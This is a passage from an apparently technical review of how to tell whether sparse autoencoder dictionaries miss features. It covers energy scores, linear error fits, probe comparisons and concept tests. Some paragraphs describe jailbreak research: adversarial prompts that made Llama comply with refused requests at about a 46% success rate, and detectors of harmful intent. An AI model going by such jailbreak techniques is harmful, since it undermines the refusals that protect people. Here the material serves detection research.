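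The average score was 527.9 for the original stories and 568.7 with typos in half the words. Modern poetry scored 558.0 and Shakespeare 600.4. To measure how well the score separates clean stories from those with typos, Suresh and colleagues used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unusual sample scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. They compared it with the entropy of the network's predictions and with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the average while allowing for the usual variation in each direction:

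| Measure | AUC, typos in 20% of words | AUC, typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

A threshold two standard deviations above the clean average correctly classified 97.7% of clean samples and 99.8% of samples with typos in 80% of their words. The scores were almost the same for SAEs trained from three other random starting points. This is good evidence that the score detects unusual text.

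It is poor evidence of a coverage gap. The small network had not been trained on typos or Shakespeare, so it probably had few features for them, and a dictionary can't miss a feature that the network doesn't have. The score seems to reflect how much the network itself has to learn from a sample. When Suresh and colleagues trained the *network* further on text with typos, samples from the top 30% of scores gave a final loss over 3% lower than samples from the bottom 10%.

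Good coverage can also raise the score. Suppose three chemistry latents, each with a training rate of 0.1%, fire correctly at strength 2. They add about 41 to the second term even if the reconstruction is perfect. Three everyday latents with rates of 10% would add 13 at the same strength. To look for gaps, one should examine the two terms separately and check whether a reference dictionary lowers the first.

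In larger networks a gap is at least possible, because the network was trained on far more text than the dictionary was. Suresh and colleagues applied a public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on chat conversations, to exam questions with typos. With typos in 5% of words, Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and more latents fired as typos increased. On a version of the exam designed to exclude questions the model might have memorised, the number of active latents rose by up to 10%. These extra latents may have fired because the typos disrupted Llama's processing or because the dictionary lacked a latent for misspelt words. A reference dictionary trained on misspelt text would help to distinguish these explanations.

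The same study includes 9,938 adversarial prompts, written to make Llama comply with requests it should refuse. About 46% succeeded, and these had a higher L0 at the last token than the rest. Of the 100 latents most correlated with success, an average of 10.2 were active on successful prompts and 5.3 on unsuccessful ones. Some difference was bound to appear, because the researchers chose those latents for their correlation with success. A detector using only the number of extra latents classified 67.8% of the prompts correctly, well above chance but far from reliable. All these latents are already in the dictionary, so their firing does not show that the dictionary is missing one.

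### Scoring images when L0 cannot change

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) presents SAID, a method for detecting unusual images with TopK SAEs. These SAEs fix the number of active latents, so SAID can't use that number and depends on which latents fire and how strongly. The paper applies SAID to two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a vision transformer (ViT) and ResNet-50.

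One method trains SAEs on several layers and records the average latent strengths for each ImageNet class. For a new image, it calculates the cosine similarity between the image's latent strengths and the average for the class the network predicts, then averages the similarities over the layers. A low average similarity means the image is unusual.

On eight collections of images outside the ImageNet classes, SAID had an average AUC of 0.924 for the ViT, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. Its lead was smaller for ResNet-50, at 0.896 compared with 0.893. Results varied widely between collections. For the ViT, SAID's AUC was 0.986 on handwritten digits and 0.726 on the hardest set of photographs.

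SAID doesn't use the reconstruction, which limits what it can reveal about gaps in the dictionary. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the activations (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 2) give the same latent strengths. The cosine similarity between those strengths is 1, so a score of this kind treats the two activations as identical, although the dictionary misses the whole feature along the third axis. Real dictionaries have many more directions, and a missing feature will usually overlap with some of them, but the part that doesn't overlap still has no effect on the score.

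The score can also fall when the dictionary has no gap. An image might combine familiar objects in an unfamiliar way, or the classifier might predict the wrong class, so the comparison uses the wrong average.

In a second experiment, more relevant to imitation, Karmacharya and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each latent from the images that activated it most strongly. GPT-5.5 then judged whether the labels of the latents most active on a new image fit that image. The labels fit ordinary ImageNet images more often than unusual ones, and the difference was larger in later layers. One would expect this if existing latents stood in for missing ones.

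But in the ViT's later layers, $k$ was 384 out of 2,048 latents, so nearly a fifth were active on every input, whether or not they fitted. The labels may also be too narrow, since they came only from ImageNet pictures. And a classifier trained on ImageNet may not represent the right concept. One could test this last explanation by training a simple classifier to recognise the new concept from the activations. If it fails, there is little reason to think the dictionary is at fault.

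### The same sentence in a different setting

Changing an input's format can change which latents fire almost as if its subject had changed. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) altered each of 1,000 short English prompts in six ways while keeping a target phrase intact. Four alterations changed the setting: an unrelated sentence in front, a competing instruction, a request to restate the text, or a format label such as "Prompt:". The other two changed punctuation or a single word. They compared latents on the last token of the target phrase, using 27 public SAEs for eight language models.

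The measurement used up to 20 latents for each prompt and kind of alteration, chosen because their strength changed a lot and mostly in the same direction across different versions of the alteration. Because the latents were chosen for their large changes, the useful result is how the alterations compare. In all 27 SAEs, changes of setting affected the strength of the selected latents more than local edits did. On a scale where the average for each SAE is 1, the four changes of setting scored 1.16 to 1.47, punctuation 0.53 and word substitution 0.31.

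The sets of active latents, which don't depend on that selection, changed greatly too:

| Alteration | Overlap with original active latents | Share of active latents that are new |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence | 0.38 | 46% |
| Competing instruction | 0.36 | 49% |
| Request to restate | 0.39 | 45% |
| Format label | 0.38 | 50% |
| Punctuation | 0.69 | 20% |
| Word substitution | 0.78 | 13% |

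Overlap here is the number of latents active both times divided by the number active at least once. Presenting a sentence in a labelled format replaced about half of the active latents on the same word. About as many latents switched off as on, so L0 would have changed little or not at all.

These changes are not necessarily errors. When Mei and Ma blocked attention to the added text in Pythia, one of the smaller models, the response to an unrelated sentence fell to 5.5% of its original size. The activation evidently carried information about the context, and some of the new latents may have represented it correctly.

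For anyone comparing firing rates, the consequence is practical. If the training text is web prose and the target is a set of chemistry exam questions, a raw comparison mixes the subject with the format. The remedy is to collect all four combinations. Here are invented firing rates for one latent:

| Subject | Prose | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1% | 4% |
| Chemistry | 1.2% | 5% |

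The latent fires five times as often on chemistry questions as on general prose. The question format alone multiplies its rate by about four, and the chemistry content raises it by only another 20–25%. The samples should therefore match in format and, as with reconstruction error, in length and token position.

A researcher can get the missing combinations by putting general-knowledge questions into the exam layout and taking chemistry prose from textbooks. If L0 or the reconstruction error rises for both kinds of exam question, the dictionary may lack latents for the exam format. That would still be a coverage gap, but adding more chemistry prose to the training data would not fix it.

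## The predictable part of the error

A missing feature leaves part of its contribution in the reconstruction error, so some of the error should be predictable from the activation itself. Engels, Riggs Smith and Tegmark built a measurement on this idea in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They call the activation variance that a dictionary leaves unexplained *dark matter*. Shi and colleagues warn that other researchers use the term for different quantities. In one 18-layer model, for example, it refers to the 39% of influence between input and output that passes through errors instead of latents. This percentage cannot be compared with an FVU.

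### Two linear fits

Write $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the error. Engels and colleagues fit two regressions. One predicts the error's squared length, which is a single number, and the other predicts the whole error vector:

$$\min_{a,\,a_0}\ \mathbb{E}\left(a \cdot x + a_0 - \lVert e \rVert_2^2\right)^2$$

$$\min_{B,\,c}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Bx + c - e \rVert_2^2$$

They score each fit by $R^2$, the share of the variance that it explains on activations left out of the fitting. For the vector, they calculate $R^2$ for each coordinate and take the average. The second fit also splits the error into two parts:

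$$e = \underbrace{(Bx + c)}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(e - Bx - c)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

The *nonlinear FVU* is the share of the activation variance that remains unexplained after adding the linear error back to the reconstruction:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} - Bx - c \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mu \rVert_2^2}$$

### What the fits pick up in small examples

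The earlier three-dimensional dictionary had latents along the first two axes, each with a threshold of 0.5. Suppose the features along those axes are always either absent or well above the threshold. The error is then $(0, 0, x_3)$, an exact linear function of the activation. The matrix $B$ has a 1 in its bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere, no matter how often the missing feature occurs.

A threshold produces a different kind of error. If the activation's first number takes the values 0, 0.4 and 2 equally often, and the latent stays off at 0.4, the errors along that axis are 0, 0.4 and 0. The best straight-line fit to these points explains only 11% of the variance in the error.

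However, if the first number is always 0 or 0.4 on the target text, the errors are also 0 or 0.4, and a linear map predicts them perfectly. A familiar feature that has become weak therefore looks the same as a missing direction.

Superposition causes the opposite mistake. In the network that stores two rare, equally common features in one number, $h = v_1 - v_2$, a dictionary with a latent for only the first feature has an error of $h$ when $h$ is negative and zero otherwise. The best linear prediction of this error is $h/2$, which explains half of its variance. The other half counts as nonlinear error, even though it also comes from the missing feature.

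Like the other measures based on the error, neither fit detects a missing feature that several latents imitate well.

The error's squared length can also be a linear function of the activation. If the feature along the third axis has a strength of either 0 or 2, the squared error is 0 or 4, which is twice the activation's third coordinate. With strengths of 0, 1 and 2, the squared errors are 0, 1 and 4, and a straight line still explains 92% of the variance. For strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, Engels and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between the prediction and the squared length, but this looks like a slip, because their formula gives 0.90.

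### Results on general text

Engels and colleagues studied 329 public dictionaries from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, covering Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the networks on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile and dropped roughly the first 200 positions of each, where reconstruction is easier. This left about 247,000 activations, of which they used 150,000 for fitting and the rest for testing. Fitting each coordinate of the error takes fewer than 5,000 coefficients, so 150,000 activations were enough to avoid serious overfitting. But they split the activations at random, so the same passages appear in both the fitting and test data, and the scores might be somewhat lower on new documents.

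The activation predicted 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length. The paper claims this range for every dictionary, although its layer-by-layer results are lower in the first few and last few layers. L0, the activation's length and the network's loss were much worse predictors. So was the token's identity, except in the earliest layers, where it did better than the activation.

For the error vector, $R^2$ ranged from 0.15 to 0.72. The paper summarises this as "about half" of the error vector, but Shi and colleagues object that an average over coordinates is not a share of the total variance. Suppose one coordinate of the error has variance 99 and $R^2$ 0.1, and another has variance 1 and $R^2$ 0.9. The average $R^2$ is 0.5, but the map explains only 11% of the total variance. Anyone repeating the measurement should weight the coordinates by their variance.

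The scores depend on the dictionary's size and L0:

| Measure | Larger dictionary, same L0 | Higher L0 |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ for squared length | Falls | Mostly rises |
| $R^2$ for the error vector | Falls | Falls |
| Nonlinear FVU | Roughly constant in middle layers, falls somewhat in others | Falls |

In the middle layers, then, a larger dictionary has less total error almost entirely because it has less linear error. Shi and colleagues give the curve fitted to the total error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B:

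$$\text{FVU}(M) = 0.186 + 2.708\,M^{-0.317}$$

By this formula, going from 16,000 latents to a million lowers the FVU from 0.31 to 0.22, and no dictionary gets below 0.186. This floor is extrapolated beyond the sizes measured, and a different method of learning the dictionary might not have the same floor. The floor is higher than the nonlinear FVU, so if the extrapolation holds, some linear error would remain in a dictionary of any size.

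Larger dictionaries also have large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. For pairs of dictionaries at layer 20, Engels and colleagues predicted the larger one's error well by multiplying the smaller one's squared error on each token by a single constant. The prediction got worse as the difference in size grew. On individual tokens, the linear error shrank in larger dictionaries while the nonlinear error stayed mostly the same. Switching to a larger dictionary from the same collection is therefore unlikely to change which tokens have the worst errors.

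### What the two parts contain

Engels and colleagues explain these results with a model of the error:

$$e = \sum_{j\ \text{missing}} v_j w_j + \text{Dense}(x) + \text{Introduced}(x)$$

The first term comes from features that have no latent in the SAE. The second, dense term is anything in the activation that a sparse sum of directions can't capture, such as noise spread over many dimensions. The third is error the SAE introduces when it badly estimates features it does have latents for. They expect the linear error to consist mostly of the first two terms and the nonlinear error mostly of the third.

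To test this, they took a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and trained a new SAE on each part of its error, linear and nonlinear. The two parts were about equally large. The SAE trained on the linear error had an FVU of 0.54, and the one trained on the nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59. They also had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each latent and use it to predict where the latent would fire. Latents trained on the linear error scored about five percentage points higher than those trained on the nonlinear error.

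These differences go in the expected direction but are small. The gap would probably be larger if only the linear error contained missing features. Interpretable latents in the linear error are also weak evidence of missing features, because the linear error is a linear map of the whole activation and can contain altered copies of features that the dictionary already covers.

Another test compared how well the activation predicts the squared length of each part. A sum of sparse, nearly perpendicular features should score high, as in the small examples. The linear error scored clearly higher than the nonlinear error, and the activation itself scored almost perfectly. But a vector can also score high without containing sparse features. If every number in it stays between 9 and 11, its squared length is almost a linear function of those numbers, because small changes to a large number change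 its square almost linearly.

Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error affect the network's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added one part back to the reconstruction, the loss recovered was roughly proportional to that part's size, though the linear part may have recovered slightly more than its share.

They also replaced the encoder with *gradient pursuit*, a search on each activation that adds latents one at a time. With the number of active latents held fixed, this reduced the total FVU by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear FVU. If most of the nonlinear error came from a poor choice of latents, a better search should have reduced it more. But a greedy search can still miss the best combination, so this doesn't rule out encoder error.

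Reconstructions from earlier parts of the network did slightly better, predicting 4–14% of the nonlinear error. The layer's own reconstruction predicted 50%, but that figure is hard to interpret because the calculation of the nonlinear error already includes $\hat{x}$.

### From linear error to missing features

To use the linear error as a measure of missing features, one needs three premises:

1. Features are directions, so each missing one adds $v_j w_j$ to the error.
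2. A linear map can separate the missing features from those the dictionary covers.
3. Other kinds of error are not linear functions of the activation.

Separating the features is hard when there are many more of them than dimensions. In one experiment, Engels and colleagues built artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, then removed some of the directions from the sum to imitate a dictionary that missed them. They added no noise, so all of the error came from missing features, and a linear map should have predicted it. But the variance the map left unexplained was low when they removed few or nearly all of the directions and highest in between.

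A short calculation shows why. Suppose the missing features account for a share $f$ of the activation variance, and that both missing and covered features spread evenly over all dimensions. No direction then belongs more to one group than to the other. The best linear map simply multiplies the activation by $f$. It explains a share $f$ of the error's variance, which gives

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = f(1-f)$$

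This is zero when nothing is missing. It is also zero when everything is missing, because the error is then the activation itself. It peaks at 0.25 when half is missing.

Real activations seem easier to separate. For the dictionary with 16,000 latents, the fitted curve gives an FVU of 0.31, so under these assumptions a linear map would explain about 31% of the error, but it explained around half. The comparison is rough because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Separation also worked better in a second artificial test, in which Engels and colleagues used reconstructions from a real dictionary as the activations, then removed latents and added controlled amounts of noise. Their estimate of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of the introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the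 reconstructions. But that test had only about 16,000 directions, all from an SAE, so they may have been easier to separate than a network's own features.

The third premise is doubtful for several reasons. One is *shrinkage*, in which latents have the right directions but activate too weakly. If every reconstruction were 90% of the activation $x$, the error would be exactly $0.1x$, which is linear in $x$. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. But the predicted error had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the activation, whereas pure shrinkage would give a cosine of 1.

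This rules out equal shrinkage of all latents as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out uneven shrinkage. If the dictionary reconstructs (2, 2, 0) as (1.6, 2, 0), the error is (0.4, 0, 0), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the activation even though no direction is missing. Gradient pursuit gives better evidence, because it refits the strengths and still removes only a small part of the error.

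The shorter reconstructions don't by themselves show shrinkage. If the error is at right angles to the reconstruction and contains 20% of the activation's squared length, the reconstruction is about 11% shorter than the activation even when every strength is correct. This may explain why O'Neill and colleagues found almost no shrinkage in Gemma Scope. They looked for the rescaling that would minimise the error, and the reconstructions needed hardly any.

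A dense subspace is a more serious alternative. If part of the activation varies on nearly every token and a sparse dictionary can't represent it with few latents, the SAE will leave much of it in the error, where a linear map can find it. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) gives evidence that such subspaces exist. The researchers took the dense latents, those that fire on a large share of tokens, in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace they span from the activations and trained a new SAE. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents than one trained after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents. The dense subspace therefore seems to come from the network rather than the training method. The dictionary in that experiment had latents for it, but other dictionaries may leave part of it in the error.

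Shi and colleagues describe a related control that Gao and colleagues ran. Reconstruction error scaled as dictionary size to the power −0.04 on random Gaussian data and −0.26 on GPT-2 activations. Ignoring any floor, a dictionary ten times larger would reduce the error by about 9% on the Gaussian data and 45% on the activations. A noise-like component of the error would therefore shrink very little as the dictionary grows.

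A limited L0 can have the same effect even when the dictionary has all the right directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that if a component of the activation spreads evenly over $k$ dimensions, keeping the $K$ largest coordinates recovers at most on the order of $K \log k / k$ of it. With $K = 50$ and $k = 3{,}000$, that is about 13%. Most of the component stays in the error, and much of it is then linearly predictable. Raising L0 would reduce this error, but new training data would not. The fall in $R^2$ at higher L0 fits this explanation, but also fits others.

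The first premise may fail too. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers whether dark matter could come from a huge number of very rare features or from structure that violates the assumptions of SAEs, such as features that lie on curves or surfaces. If a larger dictionary uses its extra latents to divide a curve more finely, its error can fall without it covering any new concept.

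The linear error is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of one kind of gap, because it also includes dense structure and weak familiar features. It doesn't cover every gap, since it leaves out missing features that a linear map can't separate or that other latents imitate.

### The medical text comparison

All the results from Engels and colleagues come from general text. O'Neill and colleagues applied the same split to medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They compared their medical SAEs, which explained more of the variance, with Gemma Scope SAEs. They present the results in a figure and state no values in the text, only the direction of each difference:

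| Measure on medical text | Medical SAEs compared with Gemma Scope |
|---|---|
| $R^2$ for squared length | Lower |
| $R^2$ for the error vector | Lower |
| Nonlinear FVU | Higher |

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that Gemma Scope misses linear structure that its latents could have represented, while the medical SAEs capture it and leave a smaller, more nonlinear error. The lower $R^2$ for the medical SAEs' error vector fits this account, but $R^2$ can also fall because the total error is smaller. In the calculation above, reducing $f$ from 0.30 to 0.15 halves the $R^2$, even though missing features still cause all of the error.

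The higher nonlinear FVU is harder to reconcile with a "smaller" nonlinear remainder. Nonlinear FVU is a share of the activation variance, not of the error, so a higher value means that the medical SAEs leave more nonlinear error, even if their total error is smaller. For example, Gemma Scope might have a total FVU of 0.30, of which 0.10 is nonlinear, while a medical SAE has a total of 0.15, of which 0.13 is nonlinear. The medical SAE would then have reduced the linear error from 0.20 to 0.02 but increased the nonlinear error from 0.10 to 0.13. The short training could have caused this by leaving the encoders less accurate. Or the paper may mean that the nonlinear share of the error is higher, which would be less surprising.

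The comparison also doesn't show whether the linear error in Gemma Scope is specific to medicine. The same dictionaries leave a lot of linear error on general text. To find out how much of the error on medical text is new, one would need the same measurements for Gemma Scope on both kinds of text, with matching lengths and positions.

### A test of the errors on code

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, looks for structure in the error by asking which features an optimal dictionary could leave out, rather than by fitting a map. His theory covers dictionaries with ideal strengths and a penalty on the sum of those strengths.

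A missing feature can stay in the error if it varies widely while each latent is off, but generally not if it occurs only when a particular latent is on. If "labrador" has no latent and is present only when the "dog" latent fires, the dictionary could lower its loss by adding part of the "labrador" direction to the "dog" latent, and an optimal dictionary would already have done so. If the errors on some text show this pattern, the dictionary isn't optimal for that text, and further training on the text would change the dictionary.

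Dorrell applied this test to GPT-2 small SAEs trained on web text. The clearest violations occurred on computer code and came from latents that responded to formatting or byte-level information in web text but fired on whitespace in code. He takes this as a sign that the dictionary could usefully have represented more of the code's structure.

A companion test looks for pairs of latents related in ways that an optimal dictionary would not allow. Among about 3,700 active latents, Dorrell found no such pairs on the training text or on English Wikipedia, but found some on French and German Wikipedia and on code. In one pair, a latent that responded to islands and beaches in web text fired inside nested indentation in code, and only when a more general whitespace latent was also active.

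These tests take little compute because they need no reference dictionary. A violation shows that the dictionary fits the text badly, but not that a direction is missing, because familiar features occurring in new combinations can also cause one.

### A proposal for separating new gaps from old ones

Fitting the map twice could help find what a dictionary misses on a new kind of input, by separating the linear error that appears on all text from the part that appears only on the target text. The procedure below is a proposal that the studies above did not test.

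1. Fit a map $(B_S, c_S)$ from activations to errors on training text.
2. Fit another map $(B_T, c_T)$ on target text.
3. Apply both to held-out target documents and compare how much error they leave.

The difference, as a share of the target variance, is

$$\Delta = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert e - B_S x - c_S \rVert_2^2 - \mathbb{E}\,\lVert e - B_T x - c_T \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mu_T \rVert_2^2}$$

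Suppose activations have four numbers and the dictionary covers only the first two. A feature along the third axis occurs in both kinds of text, and a feature along the fourth occurs only in the target text. For the activation (2, 0, 1, 2), the error is (0, 0, 1, 2), with a squared length of 5. The old map predicts (0, 0, 1, 0), which leaves a squared error of 4. The new map predicts the whole error, so the difference of 4 between the two maps comes entirely from the new feature. The old map needs a small penalty on large coefficients to keep its fourth column at zero, because the training text gives no information about that axis.

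An error that is the same on every target token doesn't affect an ordinary $R^2$, but it counts toward $\Delta$ because the old constant $c_S$ doesn't include it.

$\Delta$ can be positive because an old gap has become more common, even if no new direction is missing. In the example with two features in one number, the best coefficient is the missing feature's share of all occurrences. If the two features are equally common in training but the missing one is nine times as common as the other in the target, the coefficient changes from 0.5 to 0.9, and so the map changes. This still matters to someone working with the target text. $\Delta$ can also be close to zero when a new feature is missing. If the new feature lies in a subspace that the dictionary already reconstructs badly, the old map may predict its error.

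Two controls would help. Repeating the procedure on a second sample of general text instead of the target text would show how large $\Delta$ gets from sampling differences alone. Repeating it with a reference dictionary would show whether training on the target text removes the new linear error. If training doesn't remove it, a dense subspace or limited L0 is a more likely explanation than a lack of suitable training data.

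The main practical difficulty is that a full map needs thousands of coefficients for each coordinate, so it can easily overfit a small collection of target text. With little text, one could keep the old map and fit only a correction in a few directions. Those directions would be candidates for what the dictionary lacks, and the tokens with the largest corrections would be the ones to inspect. Koriagin and colleagues instead train new latents directly on the error for a new domain, without first separating old gaps from new ones.

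The dictionaries trained without pictures of tench would make a good first test, because the missing class is known. Photographs of the other nine classes would replace the training text used here, and a collection that includes tench would be the target. If the method works, the largest corrections should fall on the tench pictures, and $\Delta$ should be much smaller for the dictionaries trained with tench. The test would also show how much the method misses when existing latents partly approximate the missing one.

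## Testing whether a particular concept has a latent

The measures so far summarise many tokens or many latents at once, and a dictionary can do well on them while missing most features. Finding out whether it covers a particular rare concept therefore requires a test for that concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* shows the problem with artificial activations in 100 dimensions, built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which are present at a time. In one setting, the most common features occur about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. Four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones.

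### Comparing a latent with a linear probe

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a dictionary has a latent for dangerous combinations of drugs in clinical notes. The test has four steps:

1. Collect passages that contain the concept and similar passages that don't, such as notes about two drugs that are safe together.
2. Train a *linear probe* on the raw activations. This is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and compares it with a constant. If it works on new passages, the activations contain the concept in a form that a single direction can pick out.
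3. On the same training passages, score every latent by how well its firing matches the labels. Keep the best latent and the best small set of latents.
4. Compare all three on held-out passages, using precision and recall.

| Probe | Best latent | Best small set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | The concept has a latent |
| Good | Poor | Good | Several latents share the concept or imitate it |
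| Good | Poor | Poor | A coverage gap, or an encoder that leaves the right latent off |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | The network may not represent the concept in this layer |

Step 4 needs separate passages because a search over many latents always finds some that match the labels by chance. If $M$ latents are unrelated to the concept and fire independently, the highest correlation between any of them and the labels of $n$ passages is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln M/n}$. With 131,000 latents, that is 0.49 for 100 passages and 0.11 for 2,000.

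The held-out passages should also reflect how rare the concept is. Suppose a latent fires on 90% of the passages with the concept and 1% of the others. If half of the test passages contain the concept, the latent's precision is 99%. If one passage in 1,000 contains it, precision falls to 8%. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem in their first-letter experiment, where a language model wrote a short rule describing the tokens that activate the latent for "b". The rule had an F1 of 0.93 on a sample with fixed numbers of each kind of token, but 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

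To tell a missing direction from a faulty encoder, one can subtract the average activation on passages without the concept from the average on passages with it. If the two sets are otherwise well matched, the difference estimates the feature's direction $w_j$, and one can look for a decoder direction close to it. If there is one but its latent stays off on passages with the concept, that suggests the encoder is at fault. The probe's weights are less suitable for this check because training also tilts them away from interfering features.

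### London boroughs

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) looked for latents for individual concepts in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. They gave the model a prompt ending in the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet then explained what each latent fires on, and a person judged whether the explanation singled out the concept. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman did not count, but one that said "especially" Feynman barely qualified.

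This search showed that the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, which leaves about 13 of the 32 without one, though Sonnet can list the boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. The dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations, but you can't tell from that figure which boroughs lack a latent.

The 60% is rough because the search would miss a borough's latent if it ranked below fifth on the prompt or if Sonnet's explanation of it was too vague. Also, Sonnet can list the boroughs, but it may not represent each one separately in the single middle layer that the dictionaries cover. A probe trained on that layer to tell Lewisham from the other boroughs would test this.

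The earlier results on concept frequency are better supported, because they cover hundreds of concepts and three dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues plotted the chance that a concept has a latent against the concept's frequency multiplied by the number of live latents, and the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. The curves were S-shaped on a logarithmic scale, and the threshold at which a concept was as likely as not to have a latent was similar for elements, cities, animals and foods. Because the curves rise gradually, frequency isn't enough to determine whether a concept near the threshold has a latent. But it is a good guide to which concepts to test first, namely those that are common in the target text but near or below the threshold in the dictionary's training text.

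Finding a latent for a concept does not establish the latent's precision or recall. Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest activations of their "Golden Gate Bridge" latent were nearly all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that most of the latent's activations have nothing to do with the bridge. Both can be true, since weak activations may greatly outnumber strong ones. It is therefore best to report precision and recall at several activation strengths.

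Templeton and colleagues found recall harder to measure, because an unbiased sample of text about a concept is difficult to produce. As a basic check, they used the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. The latent had a higher average activation than any other latent on every sentence. This is encouraging, but the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article is about the easiest text one could choose.

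### Answerability

Some concepts take different forms in different kinds of text, which makes the search for a latent less reliable. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied *answerability*, meaning whether the network can answer a question from the text it has and what it knows. They used Gemma Scope dictionaries with 131,000 latents for two layers of the chat version of Gemma 2. With 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a standard collection of passages and questions, they found the latents that best predicted answerability from the last token and trained linear probes on the same data. At layer 31, the probes were right on about 90% of new SQuAD questions and the best latents on about 80%.

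They then tried the same latents and probes on four other datasets, with very uneven results at layer 31:

- On simple equations, where a variable's value might be missing, several latents and the probe did well.
- On IDK, whose questions resemble SQuAD's, a few latents matched the probe.
- On questions about people who might or might not be famous, some latents did fairly well and the probe did badly.
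- On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the latents did badly.

At layer 20, the latents chosen on SQuAD did worse still on the other datasets. But Heindrich and colleagues found other latents at that layer that worked well for the equations, the celebrity questions and BoolQ, so the poor transfer did not mean that the dictionary lacked latents for answerability there. One should therefore repeat the search with labels from the target distribution before calling something a coverage gap.

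Larger sets of latents outperformed the best single latent on SQuAD but not on the other datasets. The choice of labelled data also mattered a great deal. When Heindrich and colleagues used BoolQ for training, the results could be much worse, perhaps because its unanswerable questions all come from pairing a question with the wrong passage.

The network may not have one general feature for answerability. It could have several narrower ones, such as "unknown variable" and "unfamiliar person", which would explain why different latents worked on different datasets and why a probe trained on SQuAD failed on celebrities. In that case, the lack of a general latent wouldn't be a fault in the dictionary. One could train a probe on four of the datasets and test it on the fifth, holding out each dataset in turn. If the probes did well on every held-out dataset, a general feature would be more likely,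 and so would a gap in the dictionary.

### Harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the detectors' training data. Partly because of this, the team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

According to *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on this work, the team expected a classifier that used only a few interpretable latents to pick up fewer accidental patterns in the training prompts and so to work better on new ones. The prompts contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse, and the team kept some new jailbreaks for testing. But the probes on raw activations were nearly perfect. The notes also mention that seemingly interpretable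 latents often fail to fire when their concept is present.

The probes' success is good evidence that the network represents harmful intent in a way that a linear classifier can use. The latents may perform worse for at least two reasons: the dictionary may have no latent for harmful intent in general, or it may have one that stays off on many of the prompts. Comparing decoder directions, as described above, would help distinguish these two cases.

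In the broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, classifiers using latents sometimes beat standard methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argues that researchers should judge SAEs on tasks with practical value instead of on reconstruction error and similar scores. However, a dictionary could cover a concept without being useful for detecting it. For example, a perfect latent for harmful intent would not improve detection for someone who already has a perfect probe.

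### Is the comparison fair?

A common objection to these tests is that a probe learns from labels and the latents do not. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations for Imagenette, the collection of ten kinds of photograph used in the tench experiment. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.998, while the best combinations of latents reached 0.897 for TopK SAEs and 0.752 for ReLU SAEs.

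Zhang and colleagues warn that the classifier and the SAEs did not have the same supervision. The classifier used the labels to set a weight for each of the activation's 768 numbers, and it was scored on the same images it learned from. The SAEs learned without labels, and the labels were used only to choose up to 20 of their latents. The rule for combining latents was also crude, since an image counted as a match only if every chosen latent fired. A weighted sum might do better, but when Zhang and colleagues tried one with a limited number of latents, the simple rule still generally scored best for TopK.

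One reply is to give the latents the same supervision. Olson and colleagues trained linear classifiers on DINOv2's raw activations and on the latents of an SAE, with the same labels and training settings. The classifiers learned from ImageNet photographs and then sorted five sets of test images:

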